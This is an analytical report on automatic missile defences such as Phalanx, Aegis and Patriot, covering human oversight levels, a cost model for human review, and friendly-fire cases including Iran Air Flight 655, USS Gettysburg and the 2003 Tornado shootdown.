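# Autonomous Defensive Systems: Missile Defence, Emergency Countermeasures and the Limits of Automation

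## What automatic defence is and what its errors cost

The Rapier, a British anti-aircraft missile system, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017). In that time, a person or machine has to establish that an object is in the air, that it is hostile and that it should be fired at. An automatic defensive system is a machine that can do all of this and act without waiting for a person's approval. Examples include guns on warships that shoot at incoming missiles, launchers on tanks that knock down rockets, flight computers that pull a fighter jet away from the ground when its pilot is disoriented, and circuits that shut down a nuclear reactor.

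Bell Laboratories and a radar laboratory at MIT built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The US military developed automatic defences further after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and by the 1980s its Patriot batteries on land and its Aegis warships had modes that could fight a large raid without approval for each shot. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defences of this kind. Boulanin and Verbruggen later counted 89, but they included semi-automatic air defences.

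Governments have nevertheless refused the same autonomy to other machines that must respond quickly, especially those that might launch nuclear weapons in retaliation. The usual explanation is that the automated defences carry a low risk of malfunction, but this is hard to test without defining "low risk", which can mean several things.

### The chain from detection to action

Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that soldiers call the steps leading to an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the "kill chain". In air defence the chain usually begins with a radar, which sends out radio signals and picks up their reflections. Tracking joins successive detections into a path, from which a computer can calculate the target's speed, direction and likely point of arrival.

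The next step is to identify the object as hostile, friendly or civilian. Most air defence systems do this with two simple criteria, trajectory and velocity. These criteria work well for a very fast object on a collision course with a ship, but much less well for an aircraft that happens to be flying towards one. Crews therefore feed the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system during operations and mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Many missile defences also carry an identification-friend-or-foe device, which sends a query that friendly aircraft answer. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that, in practice, such a device can only confirm friends. An aircraft that does not answer may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

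When several threats arrive together, the system ranks them. A short-range gun generally targets the most imminent one, while a system that covers a city works out where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. After the decision to act, the system may fire a missile or a burst of bullets, or use electronic jamming. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 of them at once. This capacity matters in a saturation attack, when more weapons arrive at once than people can handle one by one.

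Calling a whole weapon "autonomous" therefore makes little sense without saying which link in the chain the word refers to. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this with a mine and a toaster. Both run on simple switches and work without a person once set, but the mine is far more dangerous.

### Who approves, who watches

In semi-automatic mode, the machine detects and recommends, and a person must approve each action. In automatic mode, it detects, selects and acts without approval. Supervised autonomy is automatic mode with a person watching who can stop the system. The literature mostly describes these arrangements as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, with "out of the loop" reserved for machines that nobody can stop in time.

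| Link in the chain | Semi-automatic mode | Supervised autonomy | Automatic mode without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identification | Machine proposes, person reviews | Machine, under preset rules | Machine, under preset rules |
| Choice of target | Machine recommends | Machine | Machine |
| Decision to act | Person approves each action | Machine, unless a person intervenes | Machine |
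| Action | Machine, after approval | Machine | Machine |
| Halt after an error | Machine already waits between actions | Person, with some delay | Nobody until the task ends |

People keep some control in every column because they write the rules, choose where the system operates and switch it on. A commander can also turn off existing air defences. According to Work, both Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

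Weapons with no supervision at all are rarer. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them on its own. Work rates its risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed in the years after the 1991 Gulf War, was designed to search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried that a wider or longer search would raise the risk of unintended attacks. Both weapons chose their own targets, but CAPTOR operated in surroundings that contained almost nothing it could hit by mistake.

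The line between approving and watching is less firm than it appears in the table. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, defines a person as in the loop if a decision cannot go through without them, and on the loop if they can intervene without taking part in every decision. The paper also argues that a person who merely rubber-stamps a machine's output is formally in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight, so a well-equipped supervisor on the loop may do better.

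Air defence shows how this happens. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of such systems, sets out five levels of control. At the top, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking it. Below that they choose from a list that a program suggests, or approve a target that a program has selected, or hold a time-restricted veto. At the bottom they have no part in the attack. The study finds that required approval can collapse into the time-restricted veto once the system runs at machine speed. An operator with a few seconds and one screen may press the button without having checked anything. (The study files required approval under "on the loop", where most writers would put it "in the loop", which is one reason to prefer plain descriptions of who does what.)

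In their influential paper *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and allowed each stage its own level of automation. They argued that the right level should depend on how well people perform with the automation, how reliable it is, and the consequences of its errors. These considerations are sound, but they did not specify how to weigh them against each other. A slightly less reliable machine might still be the better choice if its errors do little harm and people are slow.

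### False actions, missed threats and the threshold for acting

A defensive system can make two kinds of error. A false action is one the system takes when there is no real threat. A missed threat is a real threat that the system fails to stop or stops too late.

On the night of March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The consequences were very different, but both were false actions, a term that applies whether a person approved the shot or a machine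 fired alone.

Let p be the probability that a detected object is hostile, F the cost of a false action and M the cost of a missed threat, with both costs in the same units. If the system fires, the object may turn out to be harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·F. If it holds fire, the object may turn out to be hostile, and the expected cost is p·M. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)·F is smaller than p·M, which rearranges to

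p > F / (F + M).

If a false action and a missed threat are equally harmful, the system should act on anything more likely hostile than not. If a false action is ten times as harmful as a missed threat, the threshold rises to about 0.91. If a missed threat is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and it can be rational to fire at an object that is probably harmless. A warship alone at sea, with hundreds of sailors aboard and a fast object approaching, is near that low end. If the same ship is near a busy air route, the harm from a false action (F) is greater, and the probability that any given radar track is hostile (p) is lower.

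### What a human check is worth

A human check is a person's review of a proposed action before the system carries it out. It can prevent a false action, but it can also make the system miss a threat it would otherwise have stopped, because the review takes too long or the person wrongly rejects the action.

Suppose the machine proposes to fire. Let r be the share of false targets that the check catches, and L the share of real threats that get through because of delay or a wrong veto. Without the check, the expected cost is (1 − p)·F, assuming that every shot at a real threat succeeds. With the check, false actions cost only (1 − p)·F·(1 − r), but there is a new item, p·M·L, for the real threats lost. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the value of the check:

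V = (1 − p)·F·r − p·M·L.

A positive V means that the check saves more than it loses.

For example, in a missile raid on a ship with p = 0.99, F = M = 100, r = 0.5 and L = 0.2, the check saves 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5 and loses 0.99 × 100 × 0.2 = 19.8, so V is about −19. The check does harm even though the person catches half of the false targets, because only 1% of targets are false.

Now take a slower threat near civilian air traffic. Let p = 0.95, F = 1,000, M = 100, r = 0.5 and L = 0.05. The check saves 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 25 and loses 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 = 4.75, so V is about +20 and the check is worth making. The person is no better at spotting false targets than before, but the stakes and the time available have changed.

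This model is simplified and its numbers are illustrative. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) similarly uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation requires the person's and the machine's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The same method can compare different modes of automation.

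The formula also implies that, for given costs, a check is worth having only when p is in a middle band. When p is very high, the person mostly delays correct shots. When p is very low, it is better to hold fire without a review. The band runs from roughly 0.38 to 0.71 in the ship example and from 0.84 to 0.99 in the example near civilian traffic. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the same structure for a physician who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test that carries risks of its own. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat at once if it is above an upper one, and order the test only if it is between them.

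The band exists only if r is greater than L. A check has to stop a larger share of false targets than of real threats, or it is useless at every probability and every cost. Time pressure makes this harder, because a reviewer who hurries stops fewer false targets and one who takes longer stops more interceptions of real threats. The pressure is most extreme for active protection systems, which defend armoured vehicles against rockets and missiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can intercept a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched at least 400 metres away, and that all 17 models they found can run the whole chain without a person. If a person had to approve each interception, L would be close to 1, and no amount of skill could make up for it.

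When there is time, the value of r is doubtful. Operators often see the same radar picture as the machine, which lowers r, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers it further. People also make their own identification errors. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and human operators had made most of those misidentifications.

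The Vincennes is a harder case because it does not fit the formula. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study that compares military cadets with the general public, reports that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. Boulanin and Verbruggen give a narrower account, in which the system reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, while the officers believed it was descending to attack. In both accounts, the false action came from the crew rather than the machine. V assumes that a reviewer can only remove shots, so it overstates the benefit of human review wherever a stressed crew can also add them.

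Other simplifications bias the result in the opposite direction. If interceptors miss half the time, a delay does only half the harm the formula implies, since half of those threats would have got through anyway. The value of p also comes from the same sensors and software whose reliability is in question, so a system that is confidently wrong will produce a high p when a second opinion would be most valuable. This is the best argument for keeping a person involved even when the calculated V is negative, provided that person has a source of information other than the machine.

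### Three questions inside "low malfunction risk"

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines the risk of an autonomous system by the probability and consequences of a loss of control. Scharre says the consequences depend on how hazardous the task is and how much time passes before a person can correct the failure. Assessing a claim of "low malfunction risk" therefore means answering three separate questions: how often the system errs, how much harm an error does, and whether anyone can stop or undo it.

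The share of a system's alarms that are false depends on how many missiles and harmless aircraft it encounters, as well as on its error rates. Suppose a system wrongly classes one harmless aircraft in 10,000 as hostile and correctly recognises 99 per cent of missiles. Over a peacetime period with 100,000 harmless flights and a single missile, it will raise about ten false alarms and one true one, so an object it labels hostile is hostile only 9 per cent of the time. In a raid with 100 missiles and 100 harmless aircraft, the figure for the same system, with the same error rates, is above 99.9 per cent. A claim that a system "almost never misfires" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where it was running and what was flying nearby. Test results are similarly limited by the conditions tested. Scharre argues that an automated system may do better than people under normal conditions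 but fail badly outside the conditions its programmers foresaw, and that in complex systems such failures are unlikely on any given day but inevitable over a long enough period.

The consequences of an error depend mostly on the setting. A burst of gunfire that hits nothing over open water wastes ammunition. The same burst over a town may kill people on the ground, and a missile fired at another state's aircraft in a crisis may start a war. Armed forces have kept F down by limiting how they use existing defences. According to Scharre and Horowitz, they use them to protect bases and vehicles with people in them, and against missiles, rockets and aircraft, not against people. Aircraft fit that distinction poorly because they have people inside.

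A human supervisor usually cannot act in time to prevent the first wrong shot, as Scharre and Horowitz concede, but can prevent later ones. If a fault makes a gun fire wrongly every five seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to notice it and shut the gun down, the gun will fire wrongly about four times instead of once. With nobody watching, it may empty its magazine. The operators of today's systems also sit on the ship or base they are defending, so they can disconnect the hardware by hand if the software fails or an attacker has tampered with it. Supervision gives less protection when many weapons share a fault. Scharre warns that a single failure mode could make large numbers of weapons of the same type fail at once, and one operator's quick reaction does little against such a correlated failure.

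Stopping an error does not always undo it. Operators can restart a reactor that shut down without cause, because shutdown is a safe state, meaning a condition the system can fall back to with little harm, whereas a missile strike on an airliner cannot be reversed. Air defence also lacks a dependable safe state during an attack, because switching off the launchers prevents further false actions but exposes the people they protect to every threat still in the air.

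## The Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on warships

A warship may have as little as 30 seconds to defend itself against an incoming missile. This is mainly because the curvature of the Earth hides a missile that skims the waves from the ship's radar until it is close.

### How much time a ship has

From a height h above a smooth sphere of radius R, the line of sight meets the surface at a distance of about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by taking R as four-thirds of the Earth's real radius, or about 8,500 km. With h in metres, the distance is then roughly 4.12√h km. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the ship can first detect the missile when the two horizons meet:

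d ≈ 4.12 × (√h_radar + √h_missile) km.

For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile flying at 5 m, d is about 28 km. A missile covers this distance in about 90 seconds at 300 m/s, slightly below the speed of sound, and in about 30 seconds at 900 m/s. Mounting the radar twice as high would add less than 8 km to d.

Detection, tracking, identification and launch use up part of that time. Suppose they take 20 seconds, and the ship's interceptor missiles average 1,000 m/s. The slower missile is 22 km away at launch, and the interceptor meets it about 17 km from the ship, which leaves time for a second attempt. The faster missile is only 10 km away at launch, and the interceptor meets it at about 5 km. If a person takes ten more seconds to check the target, the interceptor meets the slower missile at about 15 km, which makes little difference, but it meets the faster one at about 500 m, which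 could be too close to save the ship.

### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with search and tracking radars mounted on it, is a ship's last layer of defence. The US Navy has fitted it to ships since 1980. It fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, depending on the version, at targets within about 1.5 km. A missile at 300 m/s crosses that distance in five seconds and one at 900 m/s in less than two, so a person would not have time to usefully approve each burst.

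The search radar sweeps the sky around the ship, and the computer discards most of what the radar finds. It discards objects that are moving away, objects below a minimum speed or above a maximum, and objects that are not heading for the ship and could not turn in time to hit it. The gun has no identification-friend-or-foe device of its own, so it treats a friendly jet that passes these tests like any other target.

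The tracking radar follows the most urgent remaining object while the computer calculates where the bullets and target will meet. Bullets take more than a second to travel 1.5 km, and in that time the missile moves several hundred metres. Once the gun opens fire, the radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the target and measures the angle between them. If the rounds pass 2 m to the left of a target 1,000 m away, the aim is off by 0.002 radians, and the gun shifts right by that amount while it keeps firing. This correction, called closed-loop spotting, makes the gun much more accurate but does not help determine whether it should be tracking that object.

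The crew exercise most of their control beforehand. They can leave the gun in standby, let it search and track but require a person to press the fire button, or put it in automatic mode. They can also adjust the speed limits within a range. A hold-fire control blocks shooting while the radars keep working. On the day USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with hold fire on, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

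This kind of caution also carries risk. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was in standby. In January 2024, by contrast, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

The Phalanx has also hit unintended targets. In October 1989, USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the US east coast. It hit the drone, but the falling wreckage still met the system's criteria for a threat, so the gun fired again. Some of those rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

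In February 1991, off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallised strips that reflects radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. According to the official account, the Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was seriously hurt. If this account is right, the gun worked as designed. The chaff met its criteria for a target, and those criteria did not cover what lay behind the target. Some people familiar with the incident doubt the official account, because chaff drifts with the wind and should be slower than the gun's minimum target speed, and because the ships were more than 3 km apart. They suspect, without direct evidence, that an operator fired the gun by accident, which would not be a malfunction either.

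A human decision more clearly triggered the 1996 accident. During an exercise in the Pacific, a US A-6E Intruder was towing a gunnery target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's engagement zone. The gun could not tell a towing aircraft from a towed target, so the ship's crew were supposed to wait until the aircraft was clear.

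A navy that counted only breakdowns would therefore record no Phalanx failures in the three cases. The system's errors have done relatively little harm, mainly because it fires bullets over a few kilometres and rarely fires at all. Neither fact shows how well it distinguishes threats from harmless objects.

### Aegis, from manual to automatic

Aegis combines a powerful radar, computers and missile launchers. Its Standard missiles can destroy an aircraft many tens of kilometres away, so an error can kill people whom nobody on the ship has seen.

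The names of Aegis's settings vary between published descriptions, but a common list has four. In manual, operators choose a target and carry out each step of the engagement. In semi-automatic, operators designate a target, the computer works out how to hit it, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but still requires a person to act before launch. Only the fourth, Auto-Special, is supervised autonomy, in which the ship fires by itself at anything that fits its rules.

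The crew enter those rules in advance, and the Navy calls them doctrine. A rule can label an object, raise an alert or, in the automatic setting, start an engagement. One rule on the Vincennes labelled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they were at least 30 nautical miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another raised an alert for inbound aircraft at 15 to 30 miles. The data tapes show that no object triggered an alert during the engagement with Flight 655, although the airliner flew inbound through that range.

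The airliner was flying at about 380 knots and never rose above 14,000 feet, so it was far outside the limits of the labelling rule. A much broader instruction came from people, in standing orders that required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, moved to correct that guidance after the shooting.

### Iran Air Flight 655

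On the morning of July 3, 1988, the Vincennes and a frigate were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. The Airbus was already at 900 feet, so the ship's radar picked it up 87 km away. The crew had about seven minutes to study it, compared with at most 90 seconds for a sea-skimming missile.

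They made their first serious mistake within about three minutes. Civilian and military aircraft both use transponder Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus was transmitting only Mode III, but an operator saw a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His display accepted replies only from an area he selected, and that area did not move with the target. He had left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. He had also looked for the flight in the airline timetable, but it had taken off 27 minutes late.

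He announced an F-14, and a colleague typed that label onto the large screen in front of the captain. From then on, the screen showed a crew member's guess alongside radar data.

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, above 12,000 feet when the captain decided to fire | Falling during the last 15 miles |
| Transponder | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100 |
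| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing, with one operator recalling 445 knots |
| Course | Inside the airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Veering into an attack position |
| Type of aircraft | No information | F-14 |

The U.S. Department of Defense investigation does not support the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis identified a civilian airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to identify a type of aircraft. Aegis did have accurate data that fitted an airliner better than a diving fighter. The investigators concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone.

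Rogers had several chances to learn of the mistake. One officer stood up and told him the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. He had told his superiors that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and they had agreed on condition that he warn it first. He held fire at that distance because the aircraft was emitting no military radar signals. His ship broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. Investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian frequency, and found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

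When the aircraft was about 10 miles away, Rogers turned the firing key. Aegis still could not launch until other crew members completed their steps. The officer coordinating air defence had been pressing the wrong buttons, and each time the console prompted him to select a weapon. Another operator had asked more than 20 times for a guidance radar that his colleagues had not authorised. They completed the sequence 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. The missiles hit the airliner 21 seconds later at 13,500 feet, killing everyone on board.

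By any reasonable definition this was a human decision, made by a captain with a semi-automatic weapon. It is less certain how much the wrong altitude influenced him. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first repeated the crew's version to the public, saying that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor.

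Aegis contributed to the confusion. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from a small display at their consoles. Crowe recommended that the main screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, and said that no one would face discipline.

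The Navy also had a reason to protect its expensive new system. When the first results leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis. The finding that the sensors worked properly is still well supported, because sailors on USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, recalled the same climb and much the same transponder code. The finding that the system "performed as designed" is less reassuring, because the design left the altitude off the screen the captain was watching.

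### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two Standard missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation.

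This time the system had poor information. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's identification-friend-or-foe equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and that the people on watch did not know it was not working properly. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had tagged the two jets "unknown".

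Investigators judged that the captain was wrong to fire, given everything available to him. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The Navy removed the captain in January 2025.

After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer responsible took almost five minutes to order a halt, Air Force Times reports. Both missiles had already been fired, so the delay did no further damage, but in a longer engagement it could have led to the loss of more aircraft. The delay shows that it can be optimistic to assume a supervisor will switch off a faulty system within seconds.

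U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's public summary, attributes the incident to insufficient joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. These problems were real, and the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group whose air defence it was running. But the summary mentions no equipment failure. Navy officers told The War Zone and other reporters that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Retraining one crew does not remove a fault that can cause correlated failures across many ships.

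On the Vincennes, Rogers would have done better to trust his system's data over what his crew were shouting. The Gettysburg's crew trusted their equipment when they should have asked whether it was working. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have helped on one ship and hurt on the other. Both crews needed to know how good their information was at that moment and to have a second source to check it against.

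It is hard to say what Aegis would have done in automatic mode. It would not have fired on Flight 655 if its rules had limited it to objects much faster than an airliner, but it would have destroyed the flight sooner if they had covered anything labelled "assumed enemy" within 20 miles, because standing orders had already given the flight that label. On the Gettysburg, a rule limiting fire to fast objects might have excluded a jet slowing down to land, but also some of the slower Houthi drones.

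### How empty the sea has to be

One argument for automating ships' defences is that there are few bystanders at sea, so simple tests of speed and course are enough. The same argument is also made for the US policy that exempts such defences from its extra review of autonomous weapons.

In 1988, eighteen commercial air routes covered at least half of the Persian Gulf's navigable waters, and more than 1,000 airline flights crossed the area each week. U.S. Department of Defense investigators wrote that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Boulanin and Verbruggen similarly write that the performance of automatic target recognition deteriorates rapidly as the surroundings become more cluttered.

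Between June 2 and July 2, 1988, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. None of the aircraft attacked, so the chance of an attack in a typical case was probably below 2 per cent. Under the threshold p > F / (F + M), firing at 2 per cent makes sense only if a missed threat (M) is at least about 50 times as harmful as a false action (F).

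The gunboat battle made an air attack more likely on July 3, and the false reports made it seem more likely still. But the probability of attack needed to justify firing was high. If the harmless alternative is an airliner with 290 people on board, and a successful attack would kill 37 sailors, as on the Stark, then counting lives alone puts that threshold at 0.89. If the attack would kill a crew of 400, the threshold is still 0.42. Rogers could not have known how many people were on board, and the loss of a warship matters for more than the lives of its crew. Still, if all that is known is that an aircraft is approaching and not answering, the probability of an attack is well below either figure.

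Friendly ships and aircraft can be clutter too. Jets returning to a carrier fly towards a group of warships every time they land, and the Missouri and the Iwo Jima were in danger because they were close to a friendly ship. Automatic fire is much easier to justify when a ship is alone and far from air routes, and the crew is certain that none of the ship's aircraft are flying. Those conditions can change within an hour, so it is better to let the crew switch automatic fire on and off than to permit it permanently for a type of weapon.

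The shooting down of Flight 655 was a human error that killed far more people than all known Phalanx accidents combined. Defenders of automation can cite this, but the comparison favours machines less than it appears to. Navies seldom let Aegis fire without approval, so there is no comparable record of its automatic decisions near airliners. Accident counts also leave out the times people rightly held fire, and the 150 challenges in June 1988 give some idea of how often that happened.

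*Meaning-less Human Control* argues that automation itself makes operators likely to fail, by turning them into passive supervisors who must suddenly make hard judgements. To have real control, it says, a person must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. The Gettysburg's crew met none of these conditions that night. They did not know that their identification equipment was faulty, their captain had lost track of where friendly aircraft were, and they accepted what their displays showed.

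The argument fits the Vincennes less well, because its crew were actively fighting gunboats, manoeuvring at 30 knots and shouting over a crowded voice circuit. The captain of the Sides, which was not in the battle, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, though he had the advantage that it was not flying towards him. Rogers had tried to avoid overload by assigning an experienced officer to watch the air picture for him, but that officer passed on the reports of a descent without checking the altitude on the console in front of him.

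## Patriot batteries and the shooting down of friendly aircraft

Patriot is the US Army's main missile system for defending troops, airfields and cities against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at eleven targets that their computers had labelled as missiles. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the batteries appear to have stopped all of them. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The batteries destroyed both aircraft, killing three airmen.

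### How a battery classifies an object

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for its crew. It normally works under a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries and passes on data from other radars.

The battery's radar tracks each object, and the computer compares its speed, height and course with stored descriptions of threats. A ballistic missile falls steeply from a great height, much faster than most aircraft fly. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, descends quickly towards the battery's radar. The battery also sends an identification-friend-or-foe query and treats the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile, because missiles carry no transponder to answer it.

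The crew then approve the shot in semi-automatic mode, or watch and stop it if necessary in automatic mode. In both modes the operator can abort the interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies at that height, and in a nuclear war commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot operates much lower, among aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in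 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use that mode.

This practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft, but the batteries shot none down, and the Army came home with great confidence in the system. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the likely results. A member of the Army team that investigated the 2003 shootings later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

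### Why an area is harder to defend than a ship

A ship's gun can ignore anything that is not going to hit the ship. If it discards every object whose course would take it more than 100 m away, it has to consider only about one in 1,000 objects that are 30 km off and heading in random directions. A battery that protects everything within 20 km of itself has to consider any object that will enter that circle, which is nearly one in four. Friendly aircraft are more likely to enter it than objects moving at random, because they return to the airfields that the batteries are protecting. They also descend as they approach.

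Friendly aircraft also far outnumber missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days of war, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. With about 60 batteries in the region, there were millions of occasions on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft.

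Patriot's two wrongful shootings made up 18 per cent of its engagements, although they amounted to only about one in every 20,000 flights (two in 41,000).

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the rear aircraft of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment queried the object and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

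The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based the criteria on the many types available worldwide, which made them so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

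Identification failed in both the aircraft and the battery. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted transponder code, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator later checked the switches. Yet the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during its mission. They thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some such failures would not show up in the cockpit. The battery could recognise Mode 4 replies but lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. It would therefore not have recognised a Mode 1 reply even if the Tornado could still send one.

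The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked full links to headquarters, not that it was in automatic mode. In its summary, the inquiry says that the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode. Hawley attributes the shooting to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The crew either approved the launch or had a minute to stop it, so a person could have prevented it in either case.

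The inquiry thought that waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown. With a few more radar measurements, the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so the crew did not need better judgement than the machine's. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

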